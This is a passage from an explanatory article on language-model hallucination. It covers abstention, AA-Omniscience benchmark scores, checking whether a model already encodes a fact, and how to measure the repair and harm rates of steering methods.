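Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The calculation shows which behaviour a test rewards, but not how much of a real model's guessing results from such tests. A penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, and evidence from small models such as Gemma and Qwen is mixed on whether they can.

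Still, developers can train a model to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong. If models do imitate the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples, confident answers in those examples would teach a model to invent, and replacing them with "I don't know" would teach it to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, argues that a model can avoid hallucinating even though it can't be perfectly accurate, because it can decline to answer.

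### How often current models guess wrongly

A test that does penalise errors shows rapid improvement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics and an index from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lower the index, abstentions don't, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. In the paper, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. In autumn 2026, *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

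Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale implies, it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave no definite answer to about 10%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon was more cautious. It was not among the top three for accuracy, so it answered at most 66% of the questions correctly and at most about 12% wrongly. The wrong answers made up no more than about 35% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. It therefore got a better index than Fable, although it knew, or at least stated, fewer of the answers.

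The share of failures that are wrong answers, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, can mislead if read alone. In an earlier version of its results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the best rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate this low by declining almost every question it would get wrong, including questions a better-informed model could answer.

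Letting small models abstain also has a large effect, by Kim and colleagues' count. When they added an instruction inviting Llama and Gemma to say "I don't know", the share of errors classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. But they stop classing a question as a confabulation if the model expresses doubt under just one of the many wordings and settings, so the models may still answer most versions of these questions confidently and wrongly. The figures also cover only questions the models originally got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the instruction would turn into abstentions.

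### Adding knowledge without checking for it first

Retrieval can correct an error whether or not the model already encodes the answer, so researchers can easily skip checking whether it does. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 15% concluded that external knowledge was needed. Most of that group, 11% of the full set, had never tested whether another wording, instruction or sampling setting would produce the right answer.

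These percentages correspond to about 14 and 10 papers, so the finding concerns a small part of the literature. It also doesn't show that the ten papers were wrong, since the models they studied may have lacked the facts. But the omission is striking because 19 of the 24 first authors the team surveyed chose the distinction between lacking a fact and misapplying it as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

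The check needs only about ten rewordings of a question, which gave nearly the same labels as 30. Of the errors that Llama and Gemma made on two sets of factual questions, 62% disappeared under at least one alternative wording or setting. Some of these successes will be lucky guesses, because the check requires only one right answer. A stricter rule could require several, or compare the rate of right answers with how often the model guesses right on a similar question about an entity it can't know.

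Retrieval may be useful even when a model knows the answer, since a user may want a source to check. Determining whether the model knows the answer matters most when retrieval is expensive, when the available documents may be out of date, or when researchers want to claim that a model lacked the knowledge.

### Counting the answers that steering spoils

A steering method that leaves a model's total accuracy unchanged may have had no effect, or it may have corrected many answers and made just as many correct ones wrong. Huang recommends testing the same questions with and without the intervention and sorting the results into four groups.

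| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | a | b |
| **Correct before** | c | d |

The repair rate is a/(a + b), the share of wrong answers that the method corrects. The harm rate is d/(c + d), the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The change in accuracy is (a − d) divided by the number of questions. If the model was already right on most questions, as in the trivia experiment, a low harm rate can outweigh a much higher repair rate.

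Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and steering then makes it decline half the questions at random. It will give about 20 wrong answers instead of 40, but about 40% of its answers will still be wrong. Huang therefore asks researchers to report coverage, meaning the share of questions answered, alongside the error rate among those answers. If the steering works, that error rate should fall, and the model should keep answering questions it gets right.

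A combined score can hide a similar trade-off. Huang cites a method called DoLa, which chooses each token by comparing the predictions of early and late layers. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. But the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the combined score rose because the model gave informative answers more often.

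Steering can also harm abilities that a factual test doesn't measure. Inference-time intervention, an early method from Li and colleagues, raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%. But it also raised the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the model became worse at predicting the next word.

Huang's other requirements would resolve several doubts about the steering experiments. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the results. Testing several steering strengths would show whether a gain remains when the loss of ability is limited. Researchers should also report how much computation each method uses and, where possible, compare methods at equal computation or equal coverage. In the medical experiment, for example, voting needed ten answers to each question, while steering needed one.
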